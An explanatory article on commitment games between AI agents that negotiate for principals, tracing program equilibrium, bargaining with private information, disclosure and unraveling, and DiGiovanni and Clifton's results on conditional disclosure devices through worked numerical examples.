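# Conditional Disclosure of Private Information in Commitment Games Between AI Agents

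## What is a commitment game, and why does private information matter in it?

When two AI agents negotiate for their principals (the people or firms they represent), each agent usually has information that the other lacks. An agent selling a company's surplus machine knows the lowest price the company would accept, and the buyer's agent knows how much the machine is worth to its own principal. If both agents revealed these figures, they would know whether a deal is possible. But each could then use the other's figure to push for a better price, so both have reason to withhold or misstate their own, and a sale that would have benefited both principals can fall through.

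In game theory, a commitment game models agents that can bind themselves before they act. It is built on a base game, the underlying interaction (the sale, for instance) in which the agents act. Each agent submits a commitment device instead of choosing an action directly. The device is a binding rule that fixes the agent's action in the base game as a function of the devices the other agents submit. Early work on these devices concerned games without private information, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example.

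### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played by programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, describes two programmers who must each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. To open it is to cooperate, and to refuse is to defect. Each programmer does best by refusing while the other allows, and worst in the reverse case, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint refusal. These payoffs fit that ordering, with A's payoff first in each cell:

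| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because A could switch to defection and get 3 instead of 2. When only one player cooperates, that player would gain by defecting, so those two outcomes are not equilibria either. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Each player therefore gets 1, although both could have had 2. A promise to cooperate does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

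Tennenholtz lets the players submit computer programs that choose for them. He uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. Each player can then submit a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

Suppose A submits that program. If B submits the same text, both programs cooperate and B earns 2. If B submits any other program, however clever, the texts differ and A's program defects. B then earns 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. B therefore cannot improve on 2, and by the same reasoning neither can A. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) calls the program CliqueBot and credits the idea of games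 between programs to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) as well as to Tennenholtz.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Against a program that always defects, B can earn at most 1, whatever program it submits, so two such programs are stable. The device makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but does not guarantee that they will cooperate.

The construction extends to any finite game. Tennenholtz defines a player's threat point as the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when it responds as well as it can. He proves that programs can sustain, in equilibrium, any combination of strategies, randomised or not, that gives every player at least its threat point. Each program contains the agreed strategies and a list of punishments, one for each player who might submit a different text. Economists call this kind of result, which describes all the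 payoffs that equilibria can reach, a folk theorem. The familiar folk theorems concern repeated games, where players can punish a cheat in later rounds, whereas programs make the same threats possible in a single round.

When players condition directly on each other's actions, their rules may fit no outcome or more than one. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) shows this with two people who are planning a holiday. If one will go exactly when the other goes, and the other will go exactly when the first stays at home, no outcome fits both rules. If each will go exactly when the other goes, two outcomes fit, and the rules do not settle which one happens. Tennenholtz's program avoids this problem because it conditions on the other program's text, which is fixed before either program runs. However, one extra space in B's file is enough to end cooperation, even if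 B's program would otherwise have behaved in exactly the same way.

Program equilibrium requires each program to see all of the other's code, and the code shown must be the code that runs. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer receives both programs and runs them, which guarantees the second condition. Agents that run on their own companies' servers have no such computer, so B could show A the cooperative program but run one that always defects, which would earn B 3 and leave A with 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, say that the need to prove which code is running is an obstacle to putting program equilibrium into practice. They treat the cooperation possible between agents with extreme transparency and credible commitments as an upper bound on what advanced agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack these abilities.

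### Private information in a sale

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know all the payoffs. A small example from Myerson's (2007) Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, shows what changes when they do not. A seller owns an object that is worth either 0 or 80 dollars to him and either 20 or 100 dollars to the only potential buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely.

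An agent's private information is its *type*, so this seller has two possible types, 0 and 80. The *prior* is the probability distribution from which the types are drawn, and all agents know it. In the sale, it gives each value a probability of one half. In a *Bayesian game*, each player knows its own type but has only probabilities for the others' types. The sale is a Bayesian game because the seller must set his terms without knowing whether the buyer's type is 20 or 100.

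In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given the prior and the other players' strategies. Suppose the seller names one price and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer accepts any price up to her value. A seller with value 0 always sells if he asks 20, earning 20, and sells half the time if he asks 100, earning 50 on average. In equilibrium he therefore asks 100.

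The buyer who values the object at 20 then leaves without it, even though the seller has no use for it. An outcome is *ex post efficient* if, once everyone knows all the types, nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. In the sale, the object must therefore change hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, which is true of every pairing except a seller who values it at 80 and a buyer who values it at 20.

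A mediator might try to achieve this by asking both sides for their values and setting the price halfway between them. This plan depends on both sides answering honestly. An agreement is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by pretending to be of another type, and this one is not. A seller with value 0 who admits it will sell for 10 to a buyer with value 20 and for 50 to a buyer with value 100, so he expects to earn 30. If he claims 80 instead, he loses the sale to the first buyer but sells to the second for 90, which raises his expected earnings to 45.

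Agents must also be willing to take part. Payoffs are *interim individually rational* if they give every type at least what it could secure while the others punish it and hide their own types from it. "Interim" means that an agent knows its own type but not yet the others'. In the sale, the harshest punishment is a refusal to trade, so the condition requires only that no type of buyer or seller expects a loss. If both sides reported honestly, splitting the difference would meet this condition. A seller at 0 would expect to gain 30, and a seller at 80 would expect to gain 5. The buyer's figures are the same.

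In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) let x(r) be the payment a seller expects if he reports the value r, and p(r) the probability that he then gives up the object. If his true value is v, his expected gain from that report is x(r) − v·p(r).

- Incentive compatibility: x(v) − v·p(v) ≥ x(r) − v·p(r), for every true value v and every report r.
- Individual rationality: x(v) − v·p(v) ≥ 0, for every true value v.

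Among the mediator's plans that meet both conditions and treat the two sides alike, Myerson finds that the best one sets a price of 20 when the seller's value is 0 and the buyer's is 20, and a price of 80 when the values are 80 and 100. In each of these cases, the sale goes ahead with a probability of only five sixths. The risk of losing the sale keeps people honest. A seller whose value is 0 now expects 33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve, the mediator blocks a sale that both parties want.

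Cleverer bargaining rules would not remove the loss. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent plan in which honesty is an equilibrium, because a mediator could collect honest reports and then work out the exaggerations and counteroffers the parties would have made. Myerson and Satterthwaite use this to prove that if the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own interval, and the intervals overlap, then no way of trading is incentive compatible, individually rational and ex post efficient unless an outsider pays a subsidy. When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best feasible plan makes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter.

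The theorem depends on that spread of values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either side may decline, produces every worthwhile sale. No single price does this in Myerson's example, where one worthwhile sale needs a price of at most 20 and another needs a price of at least 80. But fixed prices that suit everyone are a special case, and Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, still starts from the 1983 theorem to explain why private information hinders negotiation.

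### Two causes of failed agreement

The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the sale both miss out on possible gains, but for different reasons. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) draws the same distinction for states. Both sides lose something by fighting, so under broad conditions there is some settlement that both would prefer to war, and a rational explanation of war has to identify what keeps them from reaching it. Fearon accepts two main explanations: the parties cannot commit themselves to the settlement, or they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. He accepts in principle a third, that some issues cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing because states can usually offer side payments or link one issue to another.

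Fearon illustrates the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight it out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. He also models the problem as a surprise attack. Suppose a territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and a side wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.5 if both strike together. A war that both start is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, so both would prefer an even split. But a side that holds half the territory can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from striking first. Peace would hold only if each side got at least 0.7, which is impossible when the whole territory is worth 1. It fails here even though neither side has private information. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thinks it more plausible that they aggravate other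 causes of war by shrinking the range of settlements that would hold.

Private information can make bargaining fail even when the parties would keep any bargain they struck. If state A does not know how willing state B is to fight, a larger demand gets A more if B gives way but raises the risk of war. Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, and the seller who asks 100 faces the same one. A would learn nothing by asking B about its resolve, because B would give whichever answer led to the smallest demand.

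Fearon's case of Japan and Russia in 1904 adds a second obstacle, the risk that revealing private information weakens the side that reveals it. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about both sides' forces. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have made the concessions they refused. But they had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how Japan meant to win could have lowered its chance of winning. Proof would have made Japan's claims believable, but it would not have removed the risk of revealing its plans.

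Full transparency of source code addresses the commitment problem, but it can harm an agent that has private information. The gunslingers could each submit a program that leaves the other alone if and only if the other's program has the same text. But suppose the buyer's agent has code stating that its principal would pay up to 100 dollars. A seller's program that reads this code can set its price just below 100 dollars. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a counterpart may be able to read such information without disclosing its own.

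An agent might instead disclose its information only under certain conditions. Disclosure is *verifiable* if an agent can withhold its information but cannot falsify it. With *conditional disclosure*, a commitment device verifiably discloses its agent's information only if the other agents' devices meet stated conditions. For example, the buyer's device could prove her value of 100 only to a seller's device that proves the seller's value in return and is bound to trade at the halfway price. A seller with value 0 could then no longer pass for one with value 80. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with such devices, which in theory can reach efficient agreements that the need for honest reporting otherwise rules out. The question is what agents can achieve with conditional disclosure, and how much of that would be possible in practice, where someone has to build the devices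 and the other side has to be able to check them.

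## Why is commitment alone, or disclosure alone, not enough?

Conditional disclosure combines commitment with verifiable disclosure, which economists have mostly studied separately. Commitment devices let an agent bind itself to an agreement, but they don't let it prove its type. Verifiable disclosure does, but on its own it gives the agent no control over what the other side does with the proof. Each ability is enough for some agreements, but others need both.

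### Commitment without disclosure

A promise of the form "I will if you will" can be circular. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a product at 500 dollars and promise to undercut any competitor's price by 50 dollars. Each shop's price would have to be 50 dollars below the other's, so no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Howard (1971) tried to avoid such circles with a hierarchy of rules, in which players choose actions at the lowest level and the rules at each higher level respond to those on the level below. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this model found few applications because it is complex.

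Their own, simpler remedy lets a device respond to the other player's device, but not to the action that device produces. An advertisement then consists of a posted price and a rule for answering the competitor's posted price. If both shops post 500 dollars and promise to go 50 dollars below the other's posted price, both sell at 450. This removes the circularity because both posted prices exist before either rule applies.

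A commitment device does not have to compare exact texts, as Tennenholtz's program does. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other side's lawyer is also flexible, and is aggressive otherwise. Either spouse can also act without a lawyer, but the other side's lawyer then cannot react to what that spouse plans to do. With the payoffs used earlier, each spouse gets 2 if both hire flexible lawyers. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or who dismisses the lawyer and acts aggressively, gets 1. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, provided that lawyers can recognise each other's kind.

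In their folk theorem, Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game, a single set of voluntary devices is enough to reach, in equilibrium, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its threat point. "Voluntary" means that each player can still play the game without a commitment. The result goes further than Tennenholtz's because it includes outcomes that require the players to randomise together.

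Suppose two players each choose whether to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give each player 5 on average. If the players randomise separately, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way, so each averages at most 3.125 when both fight with the same probability.

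The devices can toss this coin without a mediator. Each player submits a description of the agreed lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. For example, player 1 could fight if the result is below one half, and player 2 could fight otherwise. The result is random as long as one player's number is, so neither player can bias the lottery. If the descriptions differ, both devices play their fallback actions, which the players chose to hold each other down to the threat point.

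All of this assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. Kalai and colleagues also give an example with private information, in which commitments communicate that information. A treasure lies in one of three places, and two people must meet there to dig it up. One lives at the first place and the other at the second. Each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home, and they cannot talk. Without commitment devices, they can meet at the treasure at most two-thirds of the time. With them, each person can choose a stubborn device, which stays at home, or a flexible one, which goes to the other's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it is also flexible. If each person chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

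The choice of device conveys the truth here because both people want the same thing. When interests conflict, an agent may choose the device that tells the most profitable story. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, works out what remains possible when players commit after learning their own types. The equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that meet three conditions:

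- They are feasible, which means that some combination of actions, possibly random and coordinated, produces them.
- They are interim individually rational.
- They are incentive compatible.

The first two correspond to the conditions in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. Incentive compatibility is new, and is needed because a device can respond to another device but not to the type of the agent that submitted it. In Myerson's sale, suppose a seller who values the object at 80 uses a device to ask for the price due to such a seller. A seller who values it at 0 can submit the same device. The buyer's device cannot distinguish the two sellers, so it cannot punish the dishonest one without also punishing the honest one. The threat of punishment therefore deters agents from leaving the agreement, but not from pretending to be another type and then keeping to its terms.

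In equilibrium, therefore, no type can gain by copying another type's device. Splitting the difference in the sale fails this test even with commitment devices, because a seller at 0 does better by imitating a seller at 80. For the sale, Forges's conditions are the same as those that limited Myerson's mediator. The devices can replace the mediator, but if the agreement treats both sides alike, a worthwhile sale will still fail to happen in at least one meeting out of twelve.

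Repeating the game does not easily solve the problem either. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* studies games in which each player's type affects only its own payoffs and a further condition on punishments holds, as it does in games about paying for public goods. In these games, one-shot commitment can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game. But a payoff that commitment can achieve may not be an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game, which may have no equilibrium at all.

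### Disclosure without commitment

If agents can prove their types, silence becomes informative. Suppose a machine has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and its seller can prove the quality at no cost. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller disclosed, the price would be 2.5, and sellers of machines with a quality of 3 or 4 would do better to prove it. Once they do, buyers know that a silent seller's machine has a quality of 1 or 2, and the price without proof falls to 1.5. A seller whose machine has a quality of 2 now gains from disclosure as well. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller's machine has a quality of 1. This is the unraveling argument of Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

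*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes two claims in the unraveling argument. The weaker claim is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, because no seller gains by staying silent if buyers assume the worst about silent sellers. The stronger claim is that no other equilibrium exists, because any group of seller types that stays silent together includes one that would strictly gain by disclosing.

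The stronger claim depends on how the other side can respond. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail if a buyer only decides whether to buy. If the price of the machine is fixed at 2, a buyer who expects an average quality of 2.5 will buy from any silent seller, so the best sellers gain nothing by proving their quality, and the worst seller also makes a sale.

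Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) give a more general condition for unraveling. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 paper, describes this condition using a graph. The graph has an arrow from one type to another whenever an agent of the first type would like to pass for the second. If the arrows never form a loop, the agents can reach full disclosure, because every group of types then includes at least one that no other member of the group wants to pass for. The other side can assume that a silent agent is of this type, so an agent never gains by staying silent. In the machine example, all arrows run from lower to higher quality, and the type to assume is 1.

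This safe assumption doesn't exist when hiders want to be mistaken for one another in a loop. For example, someone hiding behind either of two doors wants the seeker to think they are behind the other. Whatever the seeker assumes about a silent hider, a hider behind one of the doors benefits from staying silent.

Disclosure can also fail because it is costly, as Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed. Suppose that proving the machine's quality costs 0.6. In one equilibrium, sellers with a quality of 3 or 4 disclose, and sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 stay silent. Buyers then pay 1.5 when a seller is silent, which is more than the 1.4 that a seller with a quality of 2 would keep after paying for proof. In another equilibrium, buyers take silence to mean a quality of 1, so a seller with a quality of 2 discloses because 1.4 is more than 1.

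Recent work on disclosure costs finds the same ambiguity in richer models. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a study of managers who can disclose information to investors, shows that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists if and only if the cost never exceeds what the information is worth relative to the worst news, though partial-disclosure equilibria may also exist. A small cost therefore does not always prevent full disclosure, but *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a case in which any positive cost does. In that case, observations are exact but their age is private. If the observed quantity tends to return to its average, an observation loses less value with each further period, so the gain from proving a slightly younger age shrinks towards zero among old observations. Any positive cost then exceeds that gain for some holders. Holders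 of fresh observations certify their age, while holders of stale ones stay silent.

Doubt about whether an agent could have disclosed has a similar effect, which Dye (1985) analysed. Suppose that, in the example with free proof, half of all sellers have no proof to offer, whatever their quality. Buyers then cannot conclude from silence that quality is low. The price for a silent seller is about 2.17, and sellers who could prove a quality of 1 or 2 stay silent because buyers cannot tell them from sellers without proof. Such doubt can also hurt the party that discloses. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who announces one experiment and may then privately run others and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to pick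 among their results, no equilibrium gives the sender as much as it would get if it could bind itself to the announced experiment.

An agent may also gain nothing from disclosure because the other side takes the whole benefit. In Myerson's sale, a buyer who values the object at 20 could prove this to a seller who values it at 0. The seller would then ask 20 instead of 100, and a sale that otherwise fails would go through. But the buyer would pay exactly what the object is worth to her, so she would be no better off than if she hadn't bought it. Disclosure by every buyer and disclosure by none are both equilibria.

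Ali and colleagues study the effects of this indifference in settings where the informed party never strictly gains from full disclosure, such as sales by a monopolist, bargaining with someone who holds a veto, and insurance. They show that voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close, in equilibrium, to every pair of payoffs that could arise if the informed party committed to a disclosure rule before learning its type. Some of these equilibria leave the informed party better off than if it had no proof to give, but in insurance others leave the customer worse off. This weakens the older expectation that the ability to prove things will by itself remove the inefficiencies of private information.

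It also shows that an informed party often does not need to commit to a disclosure rule. Titova and Zhang reach a similar conclusion for a receiver with two possible actions and a sufficiently rich set of types. But in both models the receiver can respond to the disclosed information however it likes. Ali and colleagues cite work by Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) and by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) on cases in which the receiver would also gain nothing by committing itself. When the receiver could use the information to do harm, its freedom to choose a response becomes the main obstacle.

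### A war that disclosure cannot prevent

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this obstacle with a game about war, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar (2011). Their version uses symbols, and the numbers here are added as an example. Two countries dispute a territory worth 1. Country 1 offers country 2 a share, and country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole territory. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 2 knows its army's strength, but country 1 considers strong and weak equally likely.

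A strong country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2, so these are the smallest shares they will accept. If country 1 offers 0.6, it always gets peace and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak opponent accepts and country 1 keeps 0.8, while a strong opponent fights and country 1 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The low offer gives country 1 an average of 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so it makes that offer and half of all cases end in war. Each war destroys 0.2 that the countries could have shared.

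The choice depends on how likely country 1 thinks it is that the army is strong. If q is that probability, p_S and p_W are the chances of victory for a strong and a weak army, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war, country 1 makes the low offer whenever

q < (p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and a prior of 0.5 is well below it.

Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but it also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who see the army will see the weak point too. If country 1 attacks the weak point, it gains 0.05 and country 2 loses 0.15. If country 1 attacks the wrong place, it loses more than it could have gained, say 0.1, so it will not attack on a guess. Once it knows where the weak point is, it will attack, whether or not the countries also go to war over the territory.

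A strong country 2 that admits the inspectors therefore gets an offer of 0.6, suffers the attack and ends up with 0.45, whereas it would get 0.6 by staying silent and fighting. A weak country 2 would fall from 0.2 to 0.05 by disclosing. Neither type discloses, so country 1 learns nothing from silence and keeps offering 0.2. The two possible weak points also form a loop of the kind Hagenbach and colleagues rule out, since a country with its weak point in one place would want country 1 to attack the other one.

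Country 1 might promise not to attack, but after the inspection it would gain 0.05 by breaking the promise. The countries therefore face a commitment problem as well as a private information problem. Country 2 can handle both with a device that admits the inspectors only if country 1's device binds country 1 to give country 2 a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to attack the weak point. There is then no war, and a strong country 2 gets 0.7 and a weak one 0.3, each 0.1 more than without disclosure.

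Country 1 gets 0.3 from a strong opponent and 0.7 from a weak one, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than what it earned by risking war. It still has a reason to sign, because country 2 can use its device to threaten to reject every offer if country 1 submits any other device, which would leave country 1 with an average of 0.4. The countries could also share the gain more evenly. If a strong country 2 received 0.65 and a weak one 0.25, both types of country 2 would be 0.05 better off than without disclosure, and country 1 would gain the same amount on average.

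The agreement is not incentive compatible. If country 1's device had to rely on what country 2 says about its army, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.3. Country 1 would then give up 0.7 whether country 2 was weak or strong, and keep 0.3, although it could get 0.4 by always fighting. By Forges's theorem, commitment devices alone therefore cannot sustain this split. The split is an equilibrium only because the inspection exposes a false claim.

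With the numbers used here, an efficient outcome does not require conditional disclosure, although DiGiovanni and Clifton say it does. Country 1 could commit to giving country 2 0.6 of the territory whatever the strength of its army, so country 2 would have no reason to lie about it. Country 1 would keep 0.4, the same as it gets if country 2 answers any other device with war. But this works only if strong armies are common enough. If only one army in five is strong, country 1 can expect 0.52 from fighting every time, and a strong country 2 can expect 0.6. These add up to more than the whole territory, so no single split avoids war. Giving country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning works however rare strong armies are, and always leaves country 1 with 0.1 more than it would get by fighting every time.

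Combining commitments with unconditional disclosure would not achieve the same results as conditional disclosure. Peters and Szentes (2012) study devices that reveal their owners' types to everyone and punish anyone who does not reveal in return. As DiGiovanni and Clifton note, these devices leave the punishing player exploitable, because its target already knows its type. Forges's result covers a larger set of payoffs without any disclosure. In the war game, if country 2 disclosed its private information to everyone, a country 1 that had made no commitment would attack.

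### When agents can disclose part of their information

The deadlock arises because a single inspection exposes both the army and the weak point. If country 2 could prove its strength and nothing else, a strong country 2 would get an offer of 0.6 and could accept it without suffering an attack. The settlement depends only on strength, so country 1 would never need to learn where the weak point is. The outcomes compare as follows:

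| | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 | Country 1, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, low offer | 0.60 (war) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Full disclosure, no commitment | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Commitment alone, same share for both types | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Disclosure of strength alone | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Conditional disclosure, share equal to chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

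DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that a strong country 2 would prefer to prove its strength if doing so exposed no weak point, and that unraveling would follow. But in the game they describe, the strong country gets 0.6 whether it discloses or fights, because country 1 makes the offer and takes the whole gain from peace. Disclosure is then one equilibrium, and silence followed by war is another, much as in the settings that Ali and colleagues study. Country 1 could break the tie by committing to give 0.61 to any country that proves its army is strong. It would then keep 0.39, instead of the 0.2 it would get from war.

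Partial disclosure must also be technically possible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents may be in country 2's original position if disclosure means handing over source code, or all the parameters of a neural network whose parts cannot be cleanly separated. They also cite an example from Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in which a firm stays silent to protect a secret technology and so withholds other information that would have been useful to share.

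DiGiovanni and Clifton's Proposition 2 gives a general result for agents that can disclose any part of their information but cannot make disclosure conditional. After unraveling, when everyone has ruled out the types that the disclosures exclude, Forges's theorem applies to what remains. Commitment devices can then sustain a payoff if and only if it is feasible, interim individually rational and incentive compatible with respect to the information that is still private. In the war game, only the weak point is still private once the army's strength is known, and country 2 gains nothing by lying about the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton know of no general result on when unraveling goes far enough for this to hold.

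They construct an example, inspired by a model of Martini's (2018), in which it stops too early. A village lies along the left and bottom edges of a square mountain with sides of length 1. Its warriors camp somewhere on the mountain, and they are stronger the farther they are from the nearer of the two edges. An opponent offers to divide some disputed territory. If the village refuses, the opponent sends paratroopers, who want to land as close to the warriors as possible. The village wants them to land far from its houses.

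If the opponent knows only that the village has kept silent, the paratroopers aim for the average position of all the silent camps. These are the weaker camps, which fill an L-shaped strip along both edges, so their average position lies near the strip's inner corner. In equilibrium, this average is about 0.38 from each edge, at least as far from the village as any silent camp. Warriors who camp farther out disclose their position. Those who camp closer in stay silent, because disclosure would bring the paratroopers nearer to the houses. About 62 per cent of all positions are in this silent group. A camp at a distance of 0.2 could try to prove its strength while hiding its position, but this does not help if the opponent then assumes that the warriors are 0.2 from both edges and lands there.

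In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, the types of village that stay silent end up fighting, even though some of them could divide the territory with the other side in a way that is at least as good for both and better for one. That division gives more to a stronger village, so a weaker one would lie to get it. The village can disclose as much or as little as it likes, everyone knows that it can, and disclosing does not itself reduce its payoff, but it still does not disclose enough for commitment devices to prevent these fights.

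The other example, from Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), has private information on both sides. Two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the prize is a random number between 0 and 1, which the firm may disclose before bidding. In one equilibrium, neither discloses, and a firm with value v bids v²/2. It wins with probability v, so it expects to earn v² − v²/2 = v²/2. A firm with a value of 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects to earn 0.32.

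Commitment alone improves on this. Both firms can bind themselves to bid nothing and let a coin decide, which is worth 0.4 to a firm with a value of 0.8. Their values do not affect the agreement, so they have no reason to lie about them, but half the time the prize goes to the firm that values it less. With proof of both values, the firms could agree that the one with the higher value bids a token amount and the other bids nothing. The firm with a value of 0.8 would then expect almost 0.64. This agreement needs proof because it is not incentive compatible, since the firm with the lower value would like to claim the higher one. Averaged over all values, a firm expects one sixth from the equilibrium without disclosure, one quarter from the coin toss and almost one third from the agreement based on proof. Not every type prefers the agreement based on proof. A firm with a value of 0.2 expects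 less than 0.04 from it, compared with 0.1 from the coin toss.

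## How does conditional disclosure work, and what can it achieve?

A conditional disclosure device has two parts, which DiGiovanni and Clifton define as functions. The *response function* takes the other agents' submitted devices and a random signal that every device can read, such as the result of a public coin toss, and returns the agent's action in the base game. The *disclosure function* determines who learns the agent's type. It also takes the other agents' devices as input, and it returns a 1 for each agent that will learn the exact type and a 0 for each agent that will learn nothing new.

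In a sale, for example, the two sides might use a pair of devices that trade at the price halfway between their values. The buyer's disclosure function shows her value to the seller only if he has submitted the agreed device. Her response function pays the halfway price if he has submitted that device and the object is worth more to her than to him. Otherwise, it refuses to trade. The order of events is as follows:

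1. Chance draws the agents' types from the prior, and each agent learns its own type.
2. All agents submit their devices at the same time.
3. Chance draws the shared signal.
4. The disclosure functions show each agent the types that the others' devices release to it.
5. The response functions choose actions in the base game, using the signal and the released types, and these actions determine the payoffs.

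The buyer's device refers to the seller's device, which refers back to the buyer's. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this circularity as Kalai and colleagues do, by having a device check which devices the others have submitted but not what those devices will do. They treat a device as a label with the two functions attached. Buyers of every type can submit the same label, so the label reveals nothing about a buyer's value.

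An agent can also decline to commit. The other devices can detect this and respond, but they cannot detect which action the agent will then take.

### Which payoffs the devices can sustain

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can sustain any feasible and interim individually rational payoffs in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (Theorem 1), and that every equilibrium of the commitment game has payoffs with these two properties (Proposition 1). Together, these results describe the equilibrium payoffs exactly. Unlike Forges's theorem for devices without disclosure, they do not require the payoffs to be incentive compatible.

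Payoffs are feasible if some rule produces them by assigning actions, or a lottery over actions, to each combination of types. Individual rationality sets a floor under the payoffs. Let x_j(t_j) be what agent j expects from the agreement when its type is t_j, and let u_j be its payoff in the base game. Let τ be a policy by which the other agents choose their actions, given their own types. The payoffs meet the floor if, for each agent j, there is a policy τ such that

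x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ)], for every type t_j.

The expectation is over the other agents' types, which j does not know. The others don't know j's type when they punish it, so a single policy has to work against every type of j. In the sale, the floor is zero for every type.

Any ex post efficient payoff that meets the floor can be an equilibrium payoff. DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that this is true of every ex post efficient payoff, but it is not true of those below the floor. For example, if the seller gave the object away whenever the buyer valued it more, the outcome would be ex post efficient, but a seller who valued the object at all would do better by refusing.

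However, if there are finitely many types and actions, at least one efficient agreement meets the floor. The base game then has an equilibrium that the agents could play without devices. For each combination of types where its outcome is inefficient, the agents can replace that outcome with an efficient one that is at least as good for each of them. No type then expects less than in the original equilibrium, which already gave it at least its floor.

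### Why no agent gains by deviating

The proof of Theorem 1 constructs one device for each agent. The target action profile is the set of actions that produces the desired payoffs, given the types and the signal. Agent i's device then follows two rules:

- **Disclosure:** show i's type to agent j if j has submitted its agreed device, and not otherwise.
- **Response:** play i's part of the target action profile if all the other agents have submitted their agreed devices. If exactly one agent has not, play i's part of the policy that holds that agent to its floor.

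If all agents submit these devices, each device receives every agent's type, which the devices need to play the target action profile.

If agent j instead submits something else, the other devices withhold their agents' types from j but still disclose them to one another. This sharing matters because the harshest punishment may depend on what several agents know. For example, two allies who each know only the state of their own troops can resist an attacker better if they share that knowledge.

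Agent j therefore faces the punishment knowing only its own type and the prior. Its expected payoff is at most the right-hand side of the inequality above, which is no more than it would have received under the agreement. This holds for every type of every agent, so the devices form an equilibrium.

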